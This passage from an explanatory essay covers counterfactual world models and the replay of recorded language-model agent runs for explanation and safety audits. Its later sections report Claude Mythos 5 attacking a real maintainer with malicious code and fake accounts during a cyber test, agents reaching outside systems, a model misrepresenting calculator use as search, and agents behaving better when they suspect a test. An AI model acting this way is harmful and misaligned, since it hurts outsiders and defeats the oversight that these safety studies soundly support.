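Oberst and Sontag chose this model because it satisfies a condition they call *counterfactual stability*. Suppose outcome $i$ occurred, and changing the action changes each outcome's probability from $p$ to $p'$. A different outcome $j$ could have occurred instead only if its probability grew by a larger factor than that of $i$:

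$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j} > \frac{p'_i}{p_i}$$

Other mechanisms can violate this. In one of Oberst and Sontag's examples, the new action leaves the probability of the observed outcome at 25% and lowers that of another outcome from 30% to 25%. One mechanism that fits all these probabilities still implies that the other outcome would have occurred under the new action.

With only two outcomes, counterfactual stability always gives the lowest possible value of $q$. If A succeeds half the time and B 90% of the time, the Gumbel-max answer is 80%. Under this model, changing the action therefore alters as few individual results as the probabilities allow.

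That makes sense when the same event affects both actions, as when a busy packing station delays the robot on either route, but less so when each action has its own source of luck. If A and B are two slot machines, losing on one gives no information about the other, so the natural answer is one half. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data can't distinguish their mechanism from others with the same probabilities. They don't establish how much the counterfactuals would change under a different mechanism.

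They propose using the results to decide which cases an expert should review. In about 10% of the simulated records, the patient died but the model predicted survival under the new policy. A doctor who looked up those patients' charts could find the low glucose readings and discover that the model was wrong. This use is safer than presenting the predicted survival as fact.

### Finding a better sequence of actions

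An operator may ask what would have gone better without having a particular alternative in mind. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) presents a method for finding the best sequence that differs from the observed one in at most $k$ actions. The method uses the Gumbel-max model to find the transition probabilities $p_\tau$ given the observed run $\tau$.

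Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the run. Let $h(s,r,c)$ be the highest total reward to expect from state $s$ with $r$ steps left and $c$ changes still allowed, and let $a_{\text{obs}}$ be the action observed at that step. The algorithm either keeps that action or uses up one change:

$$h(s,r,c)=\max\begin{cases}R(s,a_{\text{obs}})+\sum_{s'}p_\tau(s'\mid s,a_{\text{obs}})\,h(s',r-1,c)\\[4pt]\max_{a\ne a_{\text{obs}}}\big[R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p_\tau(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s',r-1,c-1)\big]\end{cases}$$

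The result is a rule for choosing actions rather than one fixed sequence, because the best later change can depend on the random outcomes of earlier ones. When Tsirtsis and colleagues tested it on artificial data with a lot of randomness, the number of distinct sequences grew quickly with $k$. They suggest keeping $k$ small so that people can inspect the results.

They also applied the method to data from 73 people treated for depression, who each attended 10 to 20 weekly therapy sessions. The data contained a severity score and the theme of each session. Changing the theme of up to three sessions would have improved the expected outcome by more than 3% for only a fifth of the patients, and by 9.5% for one patient. The method often replaced sessions on changing negative thoughts with sessions on becoming more active, especially when the patient began to get worse. A researcher from the original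 trial called this sensible, because working on negative thoughts is hard when symptoms are severe.

That opinion supports the change as general advice but can't confirm that this patient would have improved. The method also never predicts a worse expected outcome, because it can always repeat the observed actions. Therapists may have picked themes because of things patients told them that aren't in the data, which could confound the results. Tsirtsis and colleagues warn that the results depend crucially on the chosen causal model, and they didn't test whether therapists found the results useful.

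The sequences show what could have improved an outcome, not why the therapist, or an AI agent, chose the original actions.

### When a counterfactual can be identified

*Counterfactual World Models* reviews other assumptions that can be used to determine what would have happened. Each one replaces the missing information about how chance links the outcomes of different actions.

| What the explainer knows or assumes | What follows | Where it fails |
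|---|---|---|
| A simulator can replay the same chance events | The exact counterfactual | Places that nobody can simulate exactly |
| Chance adds the same amount to the result of every action | The observed result plus the average difference between the actions | A worn motor that delivers only part of each command |
| The result is a single number, and the same luck always raises it | The result keeps its rank, so an unusually good run stays unusually good | Luck that helps one action and harms another |
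| Action and chance act as separate, smooth forces for a short time | A close approximation to the exact counterfactual | Collisions |

Ordinary data can't confirm the second or third assumption, for the same reason that they can't determine $q$, but they can sometimes reveal a problem. For example, if results vary much more under one action than under another, chance can't be adding the same amount to both. The best support usually comes from knowing how the system works, such as that a current pushes a boat whatever its heading.

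### Editing the observed trajectory

Several papers from 2026 build these ideas into world models. The models alter the run that took place instead of generating a new one from the starting state.

Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, demonstrate this with a browser game in which a dinosaur runs past cacti and birds that appear at random. If the player stood still and the question is what a jump would have done, an ordinary world model has to invent the coming obstacles as well as the jump. A counterfactual world model also receives the observed transition $o_t$, made up of the original state, action and next state, and learns

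$$\hat p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, o_t)$$

It can therefore keep the obstacles and change only the dinosaur.

If a simulator can replay the same chance events with different actions, Kim and colleagues train the model on the resulting pairs. Otherwise, they train an ordinary diffusion model, which turns random noise into the next frame. They run this model backwards to find the noise that corresponds to the observed frame, then run it forwards from that noise with the new action.

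They prove that, in the worst case, editing takes less data than imagining when the environment's randomness is complex enough or has a much larger effect than a change of action. With $N$ training pairs and $|\Omega|$ candidate models, one of which is correct, the expected error of editing is at most $(1+\log|\Omega|)/N$, however complicated the randomness is. An ordinary model also has to learn how often each chance event occurs. The proof doesn't show this advantage when the consequences of an action are harder to predict than the surroundings.

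They aim to train better agents. A high score may be due to good luck, so they compare it with the scores that other actions would have earned with the same luck. In a simple guessing task, the counterfactual model became easier to learn than the ordinary one as the noise increased. For the dinosaur game, they used the diffusion method and trained 15 agents with each model.

| | Counterfactual model | Ordinary model |
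|---|---|---|
| Difference between predicted and observed obstacles | 2.34 | 9.57 |
| Obstacles the trained agent hit | 3.77% ± 1.15 | 7.89% ± 14.10 |
| Average survival time of the trained agent | 109.0 ± 18.9 | 97.5 ± 28.2 |

The counterfactual model preserved the obstacles much better than the ordinary model and showed the requested action slightly more reliably. The evidence that it leads to better agents is weaker, because the ordinary model's results vary so much that a few very bad training runs could account for its higher collision rate.

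Kim and colleagues also prove that, with exact counterfactuals, their training method gives the right result on average under any mechanism that matches the transition probabilities. The overall success rate in the example with A and B stayed unchanged for the same reason. The choice of mechanism therefore matters much less for training, which averages over many runs, than for an explanation, which shows a user one run that could end differently under another mechanism.

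### Adding the observed surprise

*Counterfactual World Models* uses a simpler method that needs no new training. An ordinary model $\mu$ predicts the average result of each action, and the method adds the difference between two predictions to the observed result:

$$\hat s_{t+1}(a') = s_{t+1} + \mu(s_t, a') - \mu(s_t, a_t)$$

Suppose the model predicts 60 seconds for the long aisle and 40 for the short one, but a low battery makes the robot take 68 seconds in the long aisle. The method adds the eight-second difference to the short-aisle prediction, giving 48 seconds. This is right if the low battery adds eight seconds on either route, but a slow robot would probably lose less time on the shorter one.

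The method's error is larger in the case of the busy packing station. The average times are 63 seconds for the long aisle and 45 for the short one, so after a 90-second trip down the long aisle, the method predicts that the short aisle would have taken 90 + 45 − 63 = 72 seconds. The correct answer is 90, because how long the robot waits depends on when it arrives.

The paper tested the method on simulator images, using a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a model that predicts a compressed description of the next image rather than its pixels. The simulators provided the correct answers by replaying the same disturbance under other actions. In four environments, the method explained 86% to 96% of the variation in the true counterfactual results, compared with 38% to 46% for the same models without the observed outcome. A forecaster given the exact simulator but not the outcome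 explained only 49% to 51%, so observing the outcome helped more than having a perfect model.

The method did badly where the theory predicts it should. When a simulated hand had a fault that scaled each command, the method explained at most 11% of the variation, compared with about 41% for the ordinary forecast. It also failed when a disturbance determined whether a robot touched a block. The method fails on raw pixels too, because adding the difference between two average images leaves a blurred copy of the object instead of moving it.

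*WhatIf* is designed for cases involving contact. In Yang and colleagues' example, a robot pushes a red block into a blue one. Their model would use the observed motion to infer properties such as weight and friction, then predict which objects would touch under the new action. Like the JEPA method, it would add the predicted change to the observed result, but the change would depend on the inferred properties instead of being an average. Objects that neither action affects would stay as they were in the recording.

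Yang and colleagues describe the experiments they plan but report no results. One of their training checks also can't always identify the right mechanism. In this check, the model predicts a counterfactual, infers the chance events from that prediction, and has to recover the original outcome from them. Their paper gives an example of two mechanisms that data can't distinguish. Chance pushes the result in the same direction under both actions in one mechanism and in opposite directions in the other, and both mechanisms pass the check.

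### Does anchoring combine the two approaches?

Starting from a recording combines some strengths of recorded and generated examples. The background events really happened, the model only has to predict what the new action changes, and errors that affect both actions equally cancel out.

The model still predicts the change, so anchoring doesn't fill gaps in the model's training data. The recording also becomes less useful as the two runs diverge. A recorded spill in the long aisle is of little use for predicting what happens to a robot that went the other way. From then on, the edited run depends increasingly on the model and builds up errors like any other rollout. The JEPA experiments therefore apply the correction to one short transition at a time.

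None of these 2026 papers tests whether edited trajectories help people understand an agent. The closest experiment is a planning task in *Counterfactual World Models*, where a program must find the action that would have reached a goal in the event that just occurred. It succeeded in 35% to 69% of events when given the observed outcome and in 9% to 25% without it. This suggests that the method could help diagnose a failed attempt, but the program only chose actions and did not explain why the agent had chosen differently.

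An explainer who shows edited trajectories should mark which parts were recorded and state what the method assumes about how chance would have affected the outcome of the other action. If that assumption is hard to defend, the explainer can generate the trajectory under two or more such assumptions and show the user where the results differ.

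## Language-model agents in recorded runs and simulated environments

Recorded runs are easier to edit when the agent is a language model, because nearly everything it observes is text. Developers connect the model to tools such as a file system, a web browser or a database. The model writes a request, and a program carries it out and returns the result as text. An action is whatever the model writes, and the policy's input is the whole conversation so far. The environment's state also includes things the agent hasn't read, such as unopened files.

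Suppose the warehouse operator uses such an agent to order packing supplies. In one recorded run, it looks up the stock of tape, finds 12 rolls and orders 500 more. To find out what it would have done with 400 rolls in stock, the operator can change the number in the record and let the same model continue from there. Its next action comes from the real policy, so the operator doesn't need a transition model yet. But if the agent then looks up delivery times, which it never did in the recorded run, the record contains no result to return, and the operator has to get one from somewhere else.

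The operator could connect the agent to the real supplier, but the agent might then place a real order. The operator could instead have a second language model write the supplier's reply. That model then serves as the transition model $\hat{p}$, whether or not anyone trained it for that purpose. If it has no information about this supplier, it will probably generate a plausible but invented delivery time.

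Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the same trade-off in *Understanding by Reconstruction*. Runs in real environments are authentic but take a lot of resources to produce, while runs in simulated ones take fewer but may contain many invented details. They had a language model write out the steps that could have led to an existing program, then replaced the invented file contents with the real ones. They made these trajectories as training data. The trajectories would be useless for explaining an agent, because no agent made the decisions in them.

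### Searching the records

Companies store far more transcripts of agents' runs than people can read, so investigators use language models to search them. For example, the research lab Transluce built Docent, a tool that summarises and searches agent transcripts.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of runs that also had internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

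Finding the known incidents again suggests mainly that the method can catch similar ones. Claude reviewed only the 2% of transcripts that the first scan flagged. Reviewing a random sample of the rest would show how much that scan tends to miss.

Summaries can also mislead investigators. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found two examples when they studied an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Long-running agents periodically replace the earlier conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. In this case the summary called real people "personas", so someone who read only the summary would have thought they were invented. The second example involved summaries of the model's reasoning. Between 15% and 45% of these transcripts, depending on the model, contained a refusal to continue,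 which the researchers think came from the model that wrote the summaries, not from the agent.

Reading the agent's full reasoning isn't always enough either. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's automatic monitors would probably have missed harmful behaviour in another incident, because the agent's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A search should therefore also check what the agent did and what its tools returned.

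For privacy reasons, only a few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could read the incident transcripts in full, and a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed. An investigator may therefore have a recorded example that answers a user's question but be unable to show it.

### Language models as text environments

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models can stand in for text environments. Four of these involve many steps: household chores (ALFWorld), simple science experiments (SciWorld), a text adventure (TextWorld) and an online shop (WebShop). The researchers collected 40,000 to 70,000 runs of a GPT-4o-based agent in each of the four, then trained small language models to predict the environment's next reply.

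The researchers measured the world model's accuracy in two ways. One-step accuracy is the share of its replies that exactly match the real environment's. For whole runs, they let an agent work inside the world model and then replayed its actions in the real environment. The *consistency ratio* is the success rate of these replays divided by the agent's success rate when it works in the real environment from the start.

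| Environment | One-step accuracy, best untrained model given three examples | One-step accuracy after training | Consistency ratio after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 66.1% | 79.1% | 0.67 |

The trained figures are for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the ratios combine results from seven agents. Training on real runs clearly helped, so a general-purpose model is likely to simulate tool results less accurately than one trained for the task. Exact matching can understate accuracy on TextWorld, where different wordings can describe the same state. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the world model also received a description of the environment's hidden starting state, which an explainer may not have.

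Individual runs can be wrong even when the consistency ratio is high. In TextWorld, every run by a GPT-4o-mini agent ended in success according to the world model, but only 69% succeeded when replayed in the real game. The rest would have shown a user a success that didn't happen.

WebShop runs drifted mainly because the model couldn't predict the shop's varied search results. When Li and colleagues started the runs with real search results, the ratio for the GPT-4o agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

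The world models were also less reliable for agents that behaved differently from the one in the training data. In a SciWorld experiment, the ratio for GPT-4o-mini was 0.49 when all the training runs came from GPT-4o and 0.81 when the same number of runs came from four agents. Li and colleagues write that stronger agents reliably exceed 0.9, but GPT-5's ratio in their table is 0.89 in SciWorld and 0.61 in WebShop.

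### Good training data and good explanations

Li and colleagues also compared 1,000 real trajectories with 1,000 synthetic ones as training data. The same agent produced both sets. Using an agent other than GPT-4o reduced the risk that the world model would replay its own training data. Both sets contained only successful runs, but for the synthetic set the world model itself determined which runs counted as successful.

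The researchers trained copies of a small language model on each set and on mixtures of the two. In SciWorld, the copy trained on synthetic runs did as well as the one trained on real runs, and a copy trained on all 2,000 did better than either. Synthetic runs were about as useful as real ones in WebShop too.

This result shows that synthetic runs can be useful for training, but it doesn't show that they're useful for explaining an agent's behaviour. A wrong price in one tool result may do little harm in training, but a person who sees only that run may conclude that the agent ignores prices. The sets also left out failures, which are often what users want explained.

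To test explanations, researchers would show real runs to one group of people and synthetic runs to another, then have both groups predict what the agent does in new real situations. Li and colleagues measured only the success of the newly trained agents.

### Audits with invented tool results

In some safety tests, a language model simulates the entire environment. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, gives an "auditor" model a description of a scenario. The auditor then simulates the agent's surroundings and writes the results of the agent's tool calls. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that this lets researchers study dangerous behaviour without real-world harm.

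Companies use similar methods for everyday development. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests customer-service agents with synthetic tool responses, so that the tests don't change real records. A batch of 100 runs takes less than ten minutes, and these runs have exposed faults such as failed tool calls. The paper recommends using them alongside tests with real customers to make development decisions, and doesn't claim that they reproduce real use exactly.

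Realism is a particular problem in safety tests because the agent may notice that its surroundings are fake. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and read their reasoning. In 89% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated. The figure was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for each of the other models. Most models at least considered whether services such as the code-sharing site GitHub were simulated. That suspicion would be reasonable in a real cybersecurity exercise too, since these often include imitation services.

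An agent's suspicion that it is being tested can bias the results in either direction. If it thinks its targets are fake, it may do things it wouldn't do to real people, so the test overestimates the danger. It may also behave better than usual because it thinks someone is checking its conduct, which makes it look safer than it is. OpenAI says on its alignment blog that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of such tests.

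Test runs can greatly understate how often an agent breaks a rule if the agent behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 2% of runs when it suspects a test and in 20% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of test runs, it breaks the rule in 3.8% of them. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real runs, it breaks the rule in 19.1% of them. Both sets of runs show the agent's true policy, but most of the test runs sample it in situations where the agent rarely breaks the rule.

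### Starting from real conversations

Starting from real use is one way to avoid obvious signs of a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took recorded ChatGPT conversations, removed an old model's reply and everything after it, and had a new model answer instead.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, their method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions based on those prompts. But for GPT-5.4 it was no more accurate on average than assuming that every rate would stay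 the same, partly because many rates hardly changed.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find the source of such errors, they had GPT-5.4 answer again in conversations from its own release. Any mismatch with its real replies had to come from the replay system, such as tools that worked differently. These mismatches accounted for most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst prediction would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

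OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones (5.1% and 5.4%). It correctly identified nearly all of the traditional tests.

Coding agents are harder to replay because one run may depend on hundreds of tool calls. OpenAI used 120,000 recorded runs by its employees' agents and had another language model write the tool results. When a program compared simulated runs with real ones, it at first picked the simulated run as the real one only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the program could not tell them apart, when the model received the original run, the project's files from that time, past tool results, and read-only access to some real sources. The original run probably helps most when the new agent acts much like the old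 one. The test measures only whether a run looks real.

A sample of one million replayed conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. Each replay regenerates only one reply, so it can't show how the user would have responded. Privacy rules also exclude some records, including those of users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data for this purpose.

### Replaying the July incident

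UK AISI's investigation combined a recorded run with a simulated environment. In July 2026, the institute tested how well seven models could break into simulated company networks, with internet access switched on. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

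Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as simulated, which suggests that it attacked because it mistook a real person for part of the exercise. The record can't establish this because it doesn't show what the model would have done with better information. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore built a replay:

1. They stopped the recorded run just before a key action and produced a compaction summary of the work so far.
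2. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones.
3. They added up to 16 clarifications, which indicated in different ways that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.
4. They let the model continue from the edited summary. An internal version of Petri with no internet access wrote the tool results, using information from the original transcripts.
5. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it directly about the maintainer and the attack.

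They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. They counted an attack as continuing if the model harmed the maintainer, tried to, or prepared to. Each replay is a forecast from an edited starting point rather than a counterfactual.

The clarifications changed the model's answers but not its behaviour. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in all 25 replays with 16 clarifications. Adding a section that ordered it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25. The drop probably came from the direct order, since one of the 16 clarifications had already placed the maintainer out of scope.

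A simple mistake about the maintainer therefore doesn't explain the attack well. The summary contained enough information for Mythos 5 to answer correctly when asked, but the model didn't act on that information. The question may have led it to consider evidence it ignored while working. Anyone who used the model's answers to predict its behaviour would have been badly wrong.

Most of the other models showed a similar gap between answers and behaviour, but when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, including Mythos 5.

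Järviniemi and colleagues call the behaviour "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model favoured conclusions that let it continue its task. When asked about the maintainer, Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than any other model they compared, and all its invalid reasons supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers keep such files.

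As the attack went on, the model also claimed more often that the maintainer was simulated. A reviewing model judged the new tool results to be evidence against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and evidence for a link in only one. New evidence therefore doesn't seem to explain the increase. This supports the researchers' account, although the reasons a model gives when questioned may differ from what causes its actions.

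The replay can't show how much the original summary contributed to the attack, because Järviniemi and colleagues removed the misleading words from every version. It shows only that the attack could continue without those words. They also averaged over random selections of clarifications, so the main results don't show the effect of each clarification.

The simulated environment makes the results harder to interpret. In a replay, the maintainer really is simulated, so a model that says so is correct. Only 9% of Mythos 5's replays included reasoning that its tool results might be simulated, so this probably had little effect on its results. GPT-6 Astra suspected simulation so often that the researchers left it out of the main analysis. They still recommend treating harmful actions in simulations as important evidence, because models sometimes wrongly say that real situations are simulated.

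The 100 simulated exercises showed that the problem extends beyond this incident, but their rates don't predict how often it would happen in real use. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of these runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions of any kind in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) in the real tests. Each simulated exercise began with a summary of failed attempts, which may have made attacking an outsider more tempting.

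Newer Anthropic models did much better in the simulated exercises. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of runs, and Opus 5.5 never did. But in their reasoning, the newer models also mentioned that the exercise might be an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are safer or just better at recognising a test.

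The origin of the behaviour is also unknown. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured reasoning that reached convenient conclusions, but they had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model. Testing this would require changing the training and checking whether the new model still attacked.
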